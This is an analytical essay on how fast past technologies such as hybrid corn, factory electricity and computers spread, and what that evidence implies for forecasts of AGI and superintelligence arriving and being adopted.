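# How fast technologies spread, and what that says about timelines to advanced AI

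## Two questions: when advanced AI could exist and when it would be widely used

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most human knowledge work. Superintelligence means AI clearly better than the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields. Forecasters tend to combine the question of when either could first exist with the question of how long the economy would take to put it to use. The evidence for each is different. Tests of AI models show what laboratories can build, while surveys, company records and economic history show how quickly people change the way they work.

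In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code on request), but most of them used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, cite these figures to support their view that AI will transform the economy over decades. Some readers assume that the technology itself will develop slowly too. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, presents their account of how technologies spread as an argument about "the timeline for AGI". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers such figures irrelevant in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI, within 2 to 10 years, to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the research that produces their successors. It thinks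 the resulting models will be so capable that present estimates of AI's limits will no longer matter.

### Four claims

This dispute involves four kinds of claim. The first is about feasibility, meaning whether foreseeable methods and resources are enough to build superintelligence, regardless of the date. The second is about arrival, the date when a system with a stated ability first exists anywhere, even if only inside one laboratory. The third is about adoption, or how fast people and firms then decide to use the system. The fourth is about effects, or when the system changes output, jobs or public safety.

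Advanced AI can arrive only if it is feasible, but knowing when it will exist does not settle when it will be widely used. Someone may expect superintelligence in a laboratory by 2032 and still expect hospitals to be sending faxes in 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is feasible, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls it incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Yet their economic forecast does not depend on that doubt, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users and some of them warmed to the thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a weak release was no evidence for it and that a breakthrough would be no evidence against it. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) concedes that recursive self-improvement might be possible, and might speed up AI methods without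 bound, while wide diffusion stayed slow.

AI can also have effects before it is widely adopted. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, pointed out in May 2026 that their diffusion argument concerns the labour market, and that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The small share of work hours is therefore a fair guide to AI's effect on employment by 2024, but a poor guide to the harm a single capable attacker could do with it. The arrival of AGI would not by itself determine its effects either. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, treats the effect of AGI on pay and jobs as an open question that depends on how fast capabilities advance, how quickly employers adopt them and how much regulation limits automation.

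Adoption may also affect when advanced AI could exist. In the *Asterisk* debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argued that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real tasks. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that nobody can develop AGI in a laboratory alone. If so, slow adoption today would delay later capabilities, and figures on work hours would be evidence about when advanced AI could arrive. Whether this is the case depends on how much AI can learn inside a laboratory, which adoption figures don't measure.

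### From invention to diffusion

People use "rapid adoption" to describe anything from a product launch to the reorganisation of an industry. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between several stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use one of the products. Diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive enough technology it may require changes to social norms, laws and the structure of firms. The Jotwell review gives an example from legal practice: the next version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool.

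Different things slow each stage. Invention slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas or lack computing power. The move from invention to innovation slows because a model that can do something in a test may not do it reliably. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed highly accurate in the company's own validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the model's predictions relied partly on a decision they were supposed to come before.

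Caution slows adoption further where mistakes hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, and found that most still use decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression. This is strong evidence of slow adoption in high-stakes decisions, but much weaker evidence of how fast an office will take up a writing assistant. For ordinary work, they base their argument instead on the time that people and organisations need to change their habits.

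AI companies have shortened deployment, the step of making a capability available to users in a product, more than any other step. A developer can switch on a new model for hundreds of millions of people almost at once. But a capability can be widely available and still rarely used. In the *Guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, though that majority includes doctors who use it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

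Use of thinking models did not stay low. It rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically, which suggests that the product, and not just slow-changing human habits, was at least partly responsible for the low use. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably count this as a success for the patient work of building products, but it also means that low use can reflect an awkward menu as well as a deep barrier. They allow that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Buyers of personal computers in the 1990s had to wait for prices to fall and learnt a good deal in the meantime, whereas chatbot users immediately face the choice of whether to adopt. But Narayanan and Kapoor think rebuilding workflows takes as long as it ever did.

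### What counts as AGI

A predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) means little without a definition of the term. According to Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined and popularised "AGI" in 2002 to distinguish the pursuit of general problem-solving from research on narrow AI. Definitions have since multiplied, and Narayanan and Kapoor sort them by whether they refer to a system's impact on the world, its internal workings (whether it truly understands or plans), or its behaviour in controlled tests.

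Whether AGI's arrival can be separated from its diffusion depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's 2018 definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor object that no one can test this in a laboratory, because it describes the state of the world as much as the machine. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. Under an impact definition like this one, AGI cannot arrive until much of its diffusion has already happened, so slow adoption delays its arrival. Behavioural definitions avoid that problem, but a system could meet one and still be of little use in a job. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that is decided by exam questions in mathematics, physics and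 computer science.

Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher, recommends dropping the term AGI and naming the milestone that matters, such as fully automated AI research and development, which would make forecasts easier to compare. Superintelligence needs the same care because its definitions also differ. *AGI is not a milestone* describes it as AI that far exceeds human abilities on any conceivable task, while METR defines it as AI more capable at intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans. A forecaster could expect AI to meet METR's definition but never the broader one.

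### Alexander's gaps

*My AI Opinions* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts numbers on both questions. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, whether or not it is used to do them. He then estimates how long various developments would take after that point.

The diffusion gap, in his terms, is the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It includes the time taken by release, regulation and adapting the system to particular uses. The superhuman gap is the time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though different systems may lead in different fields. He names a further gap after the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It runs from AGI to an AI that could advance technology by a century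 in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories.

| Alexander's estimate | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| Diffusion gap | under 3 years | under 10 years | none given |
| Superhuman gap | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| Bostromian gap | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

He leaves one cell empty on purpose: by that point, he thinks, other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

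If the medians are right, AGI will exist in 2034, AI smarter than the top geniuses will follow in 2038, and AI will do half of knowledge work jobs in 2044. For the six years before 2044, superhuman AI would exist while people still did most knowledge work jobs. Alexander concludes that in most of the futures he expects, superhuman AI arrives before human-level AI has finished spreading.

Alexander's quartiles support his view, though less firmly than the medians alone suggest. If the two gaps were independent, the chance that the superhuman gap is shorter would be somewhere between 44% and 81%. Spreading the probability evenly within each range, and assuming either gap is equally likely to be shorter when both exceed ten years, gives about 65%. But the gaps are probably not independent, since Alexander expects a superintelligent AI to organise its own diffusion. His superhuman gap is shorter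 at both the 25% and 50% marks, so the more closely the two gaps rise and fall together, the more likely the superhuman gap is to be shorter.

The dates are less reliable than the order, because the medians of separate estimates generally can't be added, especially when the distributions have long tails towards late dates, as Alexander's do. For example, two independent waits that each follow an exponential distribution with a median of 10 years have a combined median of about 24 years, rather than 20. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, with the Bostromian kind of superintelligence appearing at about the same time. This scenario runs earlier than the sums above.

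All of these are one commentator's judgments. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's current timelines, so his dates provide little independent support for that group's. His dates also assume no catastrophe such as nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. The second assumption is a large one, because he sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI becomes impossible for humans to stop.

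The scheme is useful because it shows which estimate each piece of evidence affects. Alexander bases his date for AGI largely on the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. For the superhuman gap, he looks to chess and Go, where programs needed only a few years to get from beating professionals to beating everyone. Adoption history mainly affects his estimate of the diffusion gap. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to present in most jobs, and AI has so far spread faster, so he guesses 10 years. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the comparison, because generative AI may well have spread more slowly after accounting for hours of use and the price of a computer. If they are right and the gap is, say, 30 years, the estimated date of AGI doesn't change, but superhuman AI becomes more likely to arrive before diffusion is complete. Alexander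 lets slow diffusion delay capability itself only in the Bostromian gap, because each level of technology may have to spread before anyone can tinker their way to the next.

### The kinds of evidence

In a World Bank lecture also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches each stage with its own measure. Benchmarks, which are standardised tests, track methods. Uplift studies, which are experiments on whether a product helps people do their jobs, track applications. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track how firms and institutions later adapt.

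Historical adoption data show how many years past technologies took to reach a country and then to spread within it. Case histories of electricity, computers and self-driving cars describe what delayed their use once the technology worked. Surveys and usage records show who uses AI now, and how much. Experiments and output data measure what that use has produced; Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found measurable gains within narrow tasks and early, mixed evidence for whole economies. Growth models estimate how far total output can rise while some tasks remain hard to automate. Capability measurements are the evidence closest to arrival, because they test what the best systems can do at a given date, and forecasters use a good deal of judgment to extend them to later dates. None of this evidence directly tests whether superintelligence is feasible. Unless someone builds one, people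 have to argue about that from capability trends and theory.

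## Historical data on how fast technologies have spread

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied how farmers in the American Midwest took up hybrid corn. The share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly as it neared its limit, forming an S-shaped curve over time. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) treat that study as the starting point for theories of how technologies spread. Economists have since fitted similar curves to technologies ranging from railways to mobile phones.

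### The logistic curve

The usual S-shaped curve is the logistic function:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here f(t) is the level of use in year t, and the curve has three parameters. L is the ceiling, the level at which use settles. The midpoint, t₀, is the year in which use reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest in absolute terms. The steepness, k, sets the speed. While use is far below the ceiling, it grows by a nearly constant percentage each year, about 17% if k is 0.16, and that percentage falls as fewer possible users remain. Two states could therefore have different hybrid corn curves because farmers in one started later, adopted the seed more slowly, or stopped at a lower share.

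Since k is hard to picture, researchers often convert it into a growth duration, the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Use is at 10% of the ceiling when the exponential term in the formula equals 9, which happens ln(9)/k years before the midpoint. It is at 90% when that term equals 1/9, which happens ln(9)/k years after the midpoint. The time between the two is twice ln(9)/k:

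growth duration = ln(81)/k ≈ 4.39/k

If k is 0.16, the growth duration is about 27.5 years.

Several theories explain the S shape. In epidemic models, people learn about a technology from those who already use it, so adoption speeds up as the number of users grows, then slows when few non-users remain. Other models assume that firms differ in size, skills and costs, and that each adopts when the technology becomes worthwhile for it. Others emphasize competition, because the gains from adopting may shrink as rivals adopt or may go mainly to the first adopters. All of these theories are consistent with an S-curve, so a good fit to the curve doesn't show whether better information or lower costs would speed up adoption.

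While a technology is new, its adoption curve is a poor guide to how many people will eventually use it. Early growth is almost exponential, so a curve that soon levels off at a low ceiling fits the first few years about as well as one that levels off much later at a high ceiling. Fast early growth is still good evidence that many people want to try the technology.

### How long technologies take to reach a country

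Griliches measured the extensive margin, which is the share of possible users who use a technology at all, rather than the intensive margin, which is how much each user uses it. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that technologies no longer followed a logistic curve once the data included how much each user used them. This makes sense because the share of homes with electricity cannot exceed 100%, but the electricity each home uses can keep rising as people get richer and buy more appliances.

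Most of the long historical records don't separate how many adopters a technology had from how much each of them used it. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) covers 104 technologies in 161 countries, with data going back to 1800 for some technologies. Its figures measure machines (tonnes of sailing ships), output (tonnes of steel made by a given process) or users (households with cable television). The share of possible adopters who use a technology would be easier to interpret, but calculating it requires surveys of individual farms, firms or households, which few countries have for most technologies. It also requires deciding who counts as a possible adopter.

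To get dates out of such records, Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated an adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. They didn't look up the first recorded use. Instead they inferred the lag from the shape of the growth that followed. Leaving out adjustments for income, their approach amounts to

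log of use = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

where τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after a technology reaches a country and then flattens. A record that is still steep therefore points to a recent start, and a flat one to an early start, even if nobody kept figures in the first years. For steam and motor merchant ships, the method gives starting dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the lags run from 25 to 171 years.

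The method fails fairly often. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 pairs of a country and a technology, but kept 836 estimates. Most of the rest dated the technology's arrival in the country to more than ten years before its invention. The estimates they kept cover 15 technologies and have an average lag of 47 years, compared with 45 in the published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010). Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18%.

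Newer technologies also had shorter lags, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later they were invented. The trend was almost as steep before 1950 as after, which suggests that neither computers nor post-war globalisation started it. Comin and Hobijn point out that the trend can't continue forever. The internet, which these studies date to 1983, had an average lag of about 6 years, so at that rate technologies invented in the late 1990s would have had no lag at all.

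#### Lags converged while use diverged

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and measured intensity of use separately. The average adoption lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 for mechanised spinning spindles to 6 for the internet. For each later year of invention, the lag fell by about 0.8% in a group of 17 rich, mostly Western countries and by about 1.1% in the rest of the world. But countries outside the rich group used the average technology about half as intensively as those in it, and this gap was wider for more recent inventions.

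Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a growth model. The simulated income gap between Western and other countries grew by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9 in the historical estimates. When they held intensity of use at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820. The result depends on their model and on 25 successful technologies being representative of all the others. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a technology's presence in a country as a measure of its economic effect.

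Fink and colleagues added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile networks, for a total of 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag across these technologies is 41 years. According to their abstract, lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match their table, where the only technologies from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. Averaging the country estimates in the table gives about 55 years for technologies invented before 1950 and about 17 for those invented since. The fall is large, but 15 years is closer to the average for all technologies invented since 1950 than to the average for those invented after 2000.

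They also found that the gap in intensity had begun to close for technologies invented after 1990. By their measure, developing economies use 4G 35% more intensively than advanced ones. But all three technologies behind this finding are mobile networks, and the data measure how many people a network covers, whether or not they own a phone. For the internet, personal computers and mobile phones, which are measured by users or machines, developing economies are at only 43% to 50% of the advanced level. These data are therefore not enough to show that digital technology has reversed the old divergence.

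### How long they take to spread afterwards

The adoption lag is the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a country, and the growth duration is the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final level there. Suppose someone invents a machine in 1950, firms in a country first use it in 1970, and it reaches 10% of its final level there in 1980 and 90% in 2007. The adoption lag is 20 years and the growth duration is 27 years. Neither includes the decade from 1970 to 1980. Both measure only time after a technology's invention, so neither can help predict when AGI will be invented.

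Generative AI reached other countries quickly. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of global traffic at launch and only about 25% a month later. Growth duration is therefore the more useful comparison for AI. The largest study of it, *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026), uses the Historical Adoption of Technologies dataset (HATCH) to help judge how fast clean energy might spread. HATCH covers industrial, agricultural, medical, energy and digital technologies.

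They fitted a logistic curve to each of 5,990 national series, which covered 130 technologies in 228 countries and territories. They then dropped every series where the curve explained less than 95% of the variation or where k was below 0 or above 1. This left 1,750 series for 112 technologies, though the methods section of the unedited manuscript gives somewhat lower totals. The median k was 0.16, which corresponds to the 27.5 years calculated above. That figure describes only technologies that closely followed an S-curve, and they had dropped more than two thirds of the series.

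Greene and colleagues also measure speed relative to each technology's final level of adoption, regardless of how high that level was. A device that quickly reached a tenth of households and stopped there would have a short growth duration, while one that took 40 years to reach every household would have a long one.

Newer technologies tend to spread faster, though the trend is scattered. The median growth duration fell from 44 years for the oldest technology in the data, first sold in 1743, to 7.2 years for the newest, from 2011. The date of first sale explains 27% of the variation in speed across series, and 18% when each technology counts once. Three quarters of the series with a known date cover technologies on sale by 1936, so the data are much thinner for recent decades. Speeds also vary more among recent technologies, so the average is a less reliable guide to any one of them.

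Several traits went with speed. The table converts the median k for each group into years.

| Faster group | Median growth duration | Slower group | Median growth duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital technologies | 17 years | Infrastructure | 55 years |
| Standardised products | 23 years | Products customised for each user | 40 years |
| Simple technologies | 23 years | Complex technologies | 37 years |
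| Adopted mainly by individuals | 20 years | Adopted by both individuals and firms | 37 years |
| Doesn't replace an existing technology | 20 years | Replaces an existing technology | 34 years |

Technologies adopted mainly by firms fell in between, at about 27 years. Cheap, small products also spread faster than large, expensive ones, as did those that use little material or wear out quickly. Replacements for existing technologies spread more slowly than other technologies, and those bought by both firms and individuals spread more slowly than those bought mainly by one group. Greene and colleagues had expected the opposite in both cases, because replacements already have a market and technologies bought by both groups have two.

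Country traits mattered less. A measure of state capacity explained only 2% of the variation in speed, and spending on research and development had no significant relationship with it. No combination of technology and country traits explained more than 32%. Knowing what kind of technology AI is, when it first went on sale and which country is adopting it would therefore leave out most of what made past technologies spread quickly or slowly.

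### Is diffusion accelerating?

The three studies of adoption lags and the HATCH study all find that newer technologies spread faster. But the lag studies share much of their data and method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. There are also several reasons to doubt how large the acceleration is.

For recent technologies, the data can only include short lags. A country that takes 40 years to adopt an invention from 2009 will do so in 2049, so no dataset includes it yet. Comin and Hobijn also used a country's record only if it had more than ten annual observations, and their formula requires use to start before the first of them. Their records end in 2003, so a country must have started using a technology by about 1993 to be included. The WIPO series for mobile networks end in 2023, which moves the limit to about 2013 if Fink and colleagues kept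 the same rule. The table compares their estimates with the longest lag the data could include for each technology.

| Technology and date used | Average lag (years) | 90% of countries at or below | Longest lag possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight, 1825 | 75 | 122 | about 168 |
| Telephone, 1876 | 51 | 92 | about 117 |
| Cars, 1885 | 39 | 66 | about 108 |
| Personal computers, 1973 | 14 | 17 | about 20 |
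| Internet, 1983 | 6 | 9 | about 10 |
| 3G networks, 2001 | 7 | 10 | about 12 |
| 4G networks, 2009 | 2 | 4 | about 4 |

For railways, telephones and cars, most countries' adoption lags are well below the longest lag the data could capture, so the fall in the average from 75 years for rail freight to 39 for cars is probably real. For the four newest technologies, the slowest countries are very close to that limit, and the average leaves out any country that took longer. The 2-year lag for 4G mostly reflects how recently 4G appeared.

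The dates chosen for invention exaggerate the contrast further. Fink and colleagues date each mobile network from its commercial launch, after years of laboratory work. They date solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954, which gives a lag of 56 years, and electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973, which gives a lag of 37. Dating 4G from its first prototype would make its lag longer, and dating electric cars from the first popular model would make theirs much shorter. AI will likewise appear to spread much faster if the count starts with ChatGPT in 2022 than if it starts with the earliest neural networks.

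Failed technologies are mostly missing too. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies that had spread to both rich and poor countries, and Greene and colleagues acknowledge that public data favour products that succeeded. Leaving out failures makes diffusion look more certain in every period. It can also make diffusion seem to have sped up when it hasn't, because old technologies that started slowly, such as solar power, have had time to succeed and enter the data, while recent ones that are starting just as slowly may still look like failures or be missing from the statistics.

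The mix of technologies has also changed. HATCH's older entries include canals, railways and steel, while its newer ones include mobile phones, social media and podcasts. A person can start listening to podcasts on their own, but a factory that changes its source of power may have to reorganise its layout and work, as happened with electrification. Greene and colleagues partly tested whether this change in mix explains the trend. They found that the date of first sale still predicted speed when they controlled separately for unit size and cost, use of materials, and product lifetime. That is fair evidence that small, cheap gadgets don't account for the whole trend. But they didn't measure how much a technology requires its users to reorganise, and they acknowledge that the older technologies in their data may be more complex and more radical than the newer ones.

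The evidence is strongest that technologies from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries reached new countries sooner than those from the early nineteenth, and that digital consumer products have spread faster than most earlier goods. There is much less evidence that firms now reorganise around a new technology faster than they used to. Fink and colleagues estimate that adoption lags for technologies invented after 1990 shrink by 5.7% with each later year of invention. This figure shouldn't carry much weight in a forecast about AI, because it is based on three mobile networks and, for advanced economies, only 12 estimates.

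### Which of these traits AI has

AI has most of the traits associated with fast adoption by individuals. It is recent and digital, and a chatbot is a standardised product that costs little or nothing to try and runs on devices people already own. If AI followed the median digital technology in HATCH, its use would rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about 17 years. A quarter of the digital series took less than about 13 years.

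In organisations, AI looks more like the groups of technologies that spread slowly. A system that handles insurance claims, for example, is complex, replaces an existing way of working, and has to be customised to one company's records and rules. Both firms and individuals adopt AI, and technologies adopted by both spread more slowly than those in the other two adopter groups. The computing capacity behind AI also requires large, expensive buildings, which might limit how intensively people can use AI before it limits how many use it.

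AI's low price may also matter less to firms than it seems. Among technologies adopted mainly by firms, Greene and colleagues found no link between how fast a technology spread and its unit size and cost, material use or lifetime. When size and cost were similar, individuals adopted technologies more slowly than firms did, so consumer technologies probably spread faster overall because they were small and cheap. AI's low price is therefore a good reason to expect fast personal use, but a weak reason to expect firms to rebuild their work around it quickly.

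These speeds also give a rough check on Alexander's ten-year diffusion gap, which ends when AI does half of knowledge work jobs. On a logistic curve that levels off at 100%, going from 10% to 50% takes ln(9)/k years, and going from 1% to 50% takes ln(99)/k. At the median digital speed (k = 0.26), these take about 8 and 18 years. If AI already does 10% of the jobs when AGI first exists, ten years would be ordinary for a digital technology. If it does only 1%, ten years would require a k of about 0.46, faster than at least three quarters of the digital series. The comparison probably makes fast diffusion of AI look more likely than it is, because most of the digital series count users or devices, and having AI do a job is a much more intensive use.

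People who expect superintelligence soon can reply that this evidence covers the wrong kind of technology. Nothing in HATCH could plan its own installation, train the staff or rewrite a company's software, and Alexander expects that a superintelligent AI could organise its own diffusion. Historical data provide no test of that claim. The results also can't show the fastest spread on record, because Greene and colleagues dropped every series with a k above 1, which means any technology that went from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in less than 4.4 years. They did so because such growth may be implausible. The lack of faster cases in their results is therefore no evidence that faster diffusion is impossible. But these records offer no precedent for it, so anyone who predicts it for AI has to argue from what AI will be able to do.

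## Case histories: electricity, computers and self-driving cars

Electric motors supplied about 25% of the power for driving machinery in American factories in 1909 and 78% in 1929. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, has a growth duration of about 37 years, the same as the median for complex technologies in HATCH. The curve doesn't show why the change took so long, so to explain that, historians look at what people could buy in a given year, what else they needed and what stopped them.

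A new technology can spread slowly because it is immature, meaning too weak, unreliable or expensive for most jobs. It can also work well but lack complements, the other things that make it useful, such as power lines, software or trained staff. Rules and habits can hold back a technology that is otherwise ready. Missing complements, rules and habits slow diffusion, but an immature technology is still being invented.

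### Factory electrification

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990; a dynamo is an electric generator) made factory electrification the standard comparison for economists puzzled by the small early gains from computers. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) uses engineers' reports from the time to trace the switch to electric power inside the factories.

Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

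Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside was organised as before.

In the 1890s some owners began to use group drive, dividing their machines into groups that each had their own motor and a short shaft. A department could now start or stop on its own, and coal use typically fell by 20% to 25%. But fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

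With unit drive, every machine had its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against this for all but the largest machines, because the separate motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the group. The main benefit turned out to be freedom to arrange the factory. Owners could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had been, and add a department without hanging new shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Manufacturers with disappointing results were probably less likely to report them, so the average gain may have been smaller.

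Factory owners got the most from unit drive in new buildings. Without heavy shafts to support, a factory could be a light, single-storey structure where materials moved in a line. David and Wright argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that many firms made this change only in the 1920s, when good conditions for investment let them build new plants.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | State of the technology |
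|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | Motors turn existing shafts; some new factories use group drive |
| 1909 | 25% | Group drive is common; factories generate most of their own electricity |
| 1919 | 53% | Group drive is still common; factories buy most of their electricity |
| 1929 | 78% | Unit drive is the most common arrangement |

Total factor productivity in manufacturing, the ratio of output to combined inputs of labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electrification is one candidate, and rising wages are another. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganise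 work around fewer and better-trained people. Earlier studies cited in *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing to electrification.

#### Why owners waited

Factories were slow to electrify partly because the equipment wasn't ready. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described motors built into machine tools as a trend. Alternating-current motors were simpler and cheaper than the older direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to vary, which ruled them out for some work. Cheap electricity also came late, because power companies needed steam turbines, which became the dominant kind of engine only around 1917, and networks large enough to use their capacity.

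It also made no sense for owners to scrap a working factory to save a little fuel. Habit may also have slowed adoption, though its effect is harder to measure. The engineer H. C. Spaulding was already recommending group drive in 1891, when most manufacturers still thought of electricity as a way of bringing power to the factory door. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* suggests that owners may have struggled to imagine changing everything about a factory, including how they recruited, trained and paid workers.

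Damron's factory records from North Carolina help distinguish between these explanations. The share of the state's textile mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Damron followed the same mills over time, so he could account for lasting differences between them, such as location. Mills that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to mills that didn't, and extra machinery and energy explained little of the gain in output per worker.

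Damron then looked at which factories switched to electricity. Those running on water power were less likely to switch than those running on steam, which he attributes to the money their owners had already invested in water power. Corporations switched more often than partnerships and sole owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made switching more likely, but only within about 30 km. These findings are good evidence that some owners missed gains that others were already making, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to wait, since a mill owner with no credit and no power line nearby would have had to pay much more for the same motor.

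### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This became known as Solow's paradox, or the productivity paradox. David (1989) replied that people in 1900 could have said that dynamos were visible "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

The simplest explanation for the paradox is that computers were still a small part of the economy's equipment. According to estimates that David and Wright cite, computers and other office machines provided 1.5% of the services of all business equipment in 1979. That share rose to 4.9% by 1985 and 13.8% by 1990. David and Wright conclude that computerisation in the American economy of the late 1980s had gone about as far as factory electrification had at the start of the century. Such estimates usually count a faster computer as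 more equipment, so their growth reflects both the spread of computers and improvements in them.

The personal computer was a general-purpose device, so firms also had to adapt it to their work and figure out what their staff should do differently. David and Wright think the industry's choice of such flexible machines weakened the link between buying a computer and doing a particular job better. A tool built for one task would have been easier to put to use, but useful to fewer people.

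Some of the adjustment may have come through new firms, much as new factories had made it easier to use unit drive. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) find that firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later had 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998. But firms are always opening and closing, so this share doesn't show that computers caused the turnover. In industries more exposed to automation, established firms had clearly lost ground by 1982. The estimated later gain for new firms in those industries is smaller than its standard error, so it is too uncertain to count as a finding.

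Growth in output per hour in American business eventually picked up, from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to nearly 3% a year over the next decade, then slowed again. Some of the rise came from making computers and chips, which were improving very quickly, and some from firms that used them. The surge lasted only about as long as the one in the 1920s.

#### How reorganisation distorts the figures

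Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) use the productivity J-curve to explain why measured gains come late. When a firm adopts a general-purpose technology, its staff spend time redesigning processes, writing procedures and training one another. This work is an investment because it raises later output, but national accounts often include only the hours worked and leave out what they produced.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of goods a year. In the second year, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the work around new software. In the third year, those ten go back to making goods, and the new methods let the 100 workers make 115 units.

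| Year | Goods made | Value of redesign work | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 115 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

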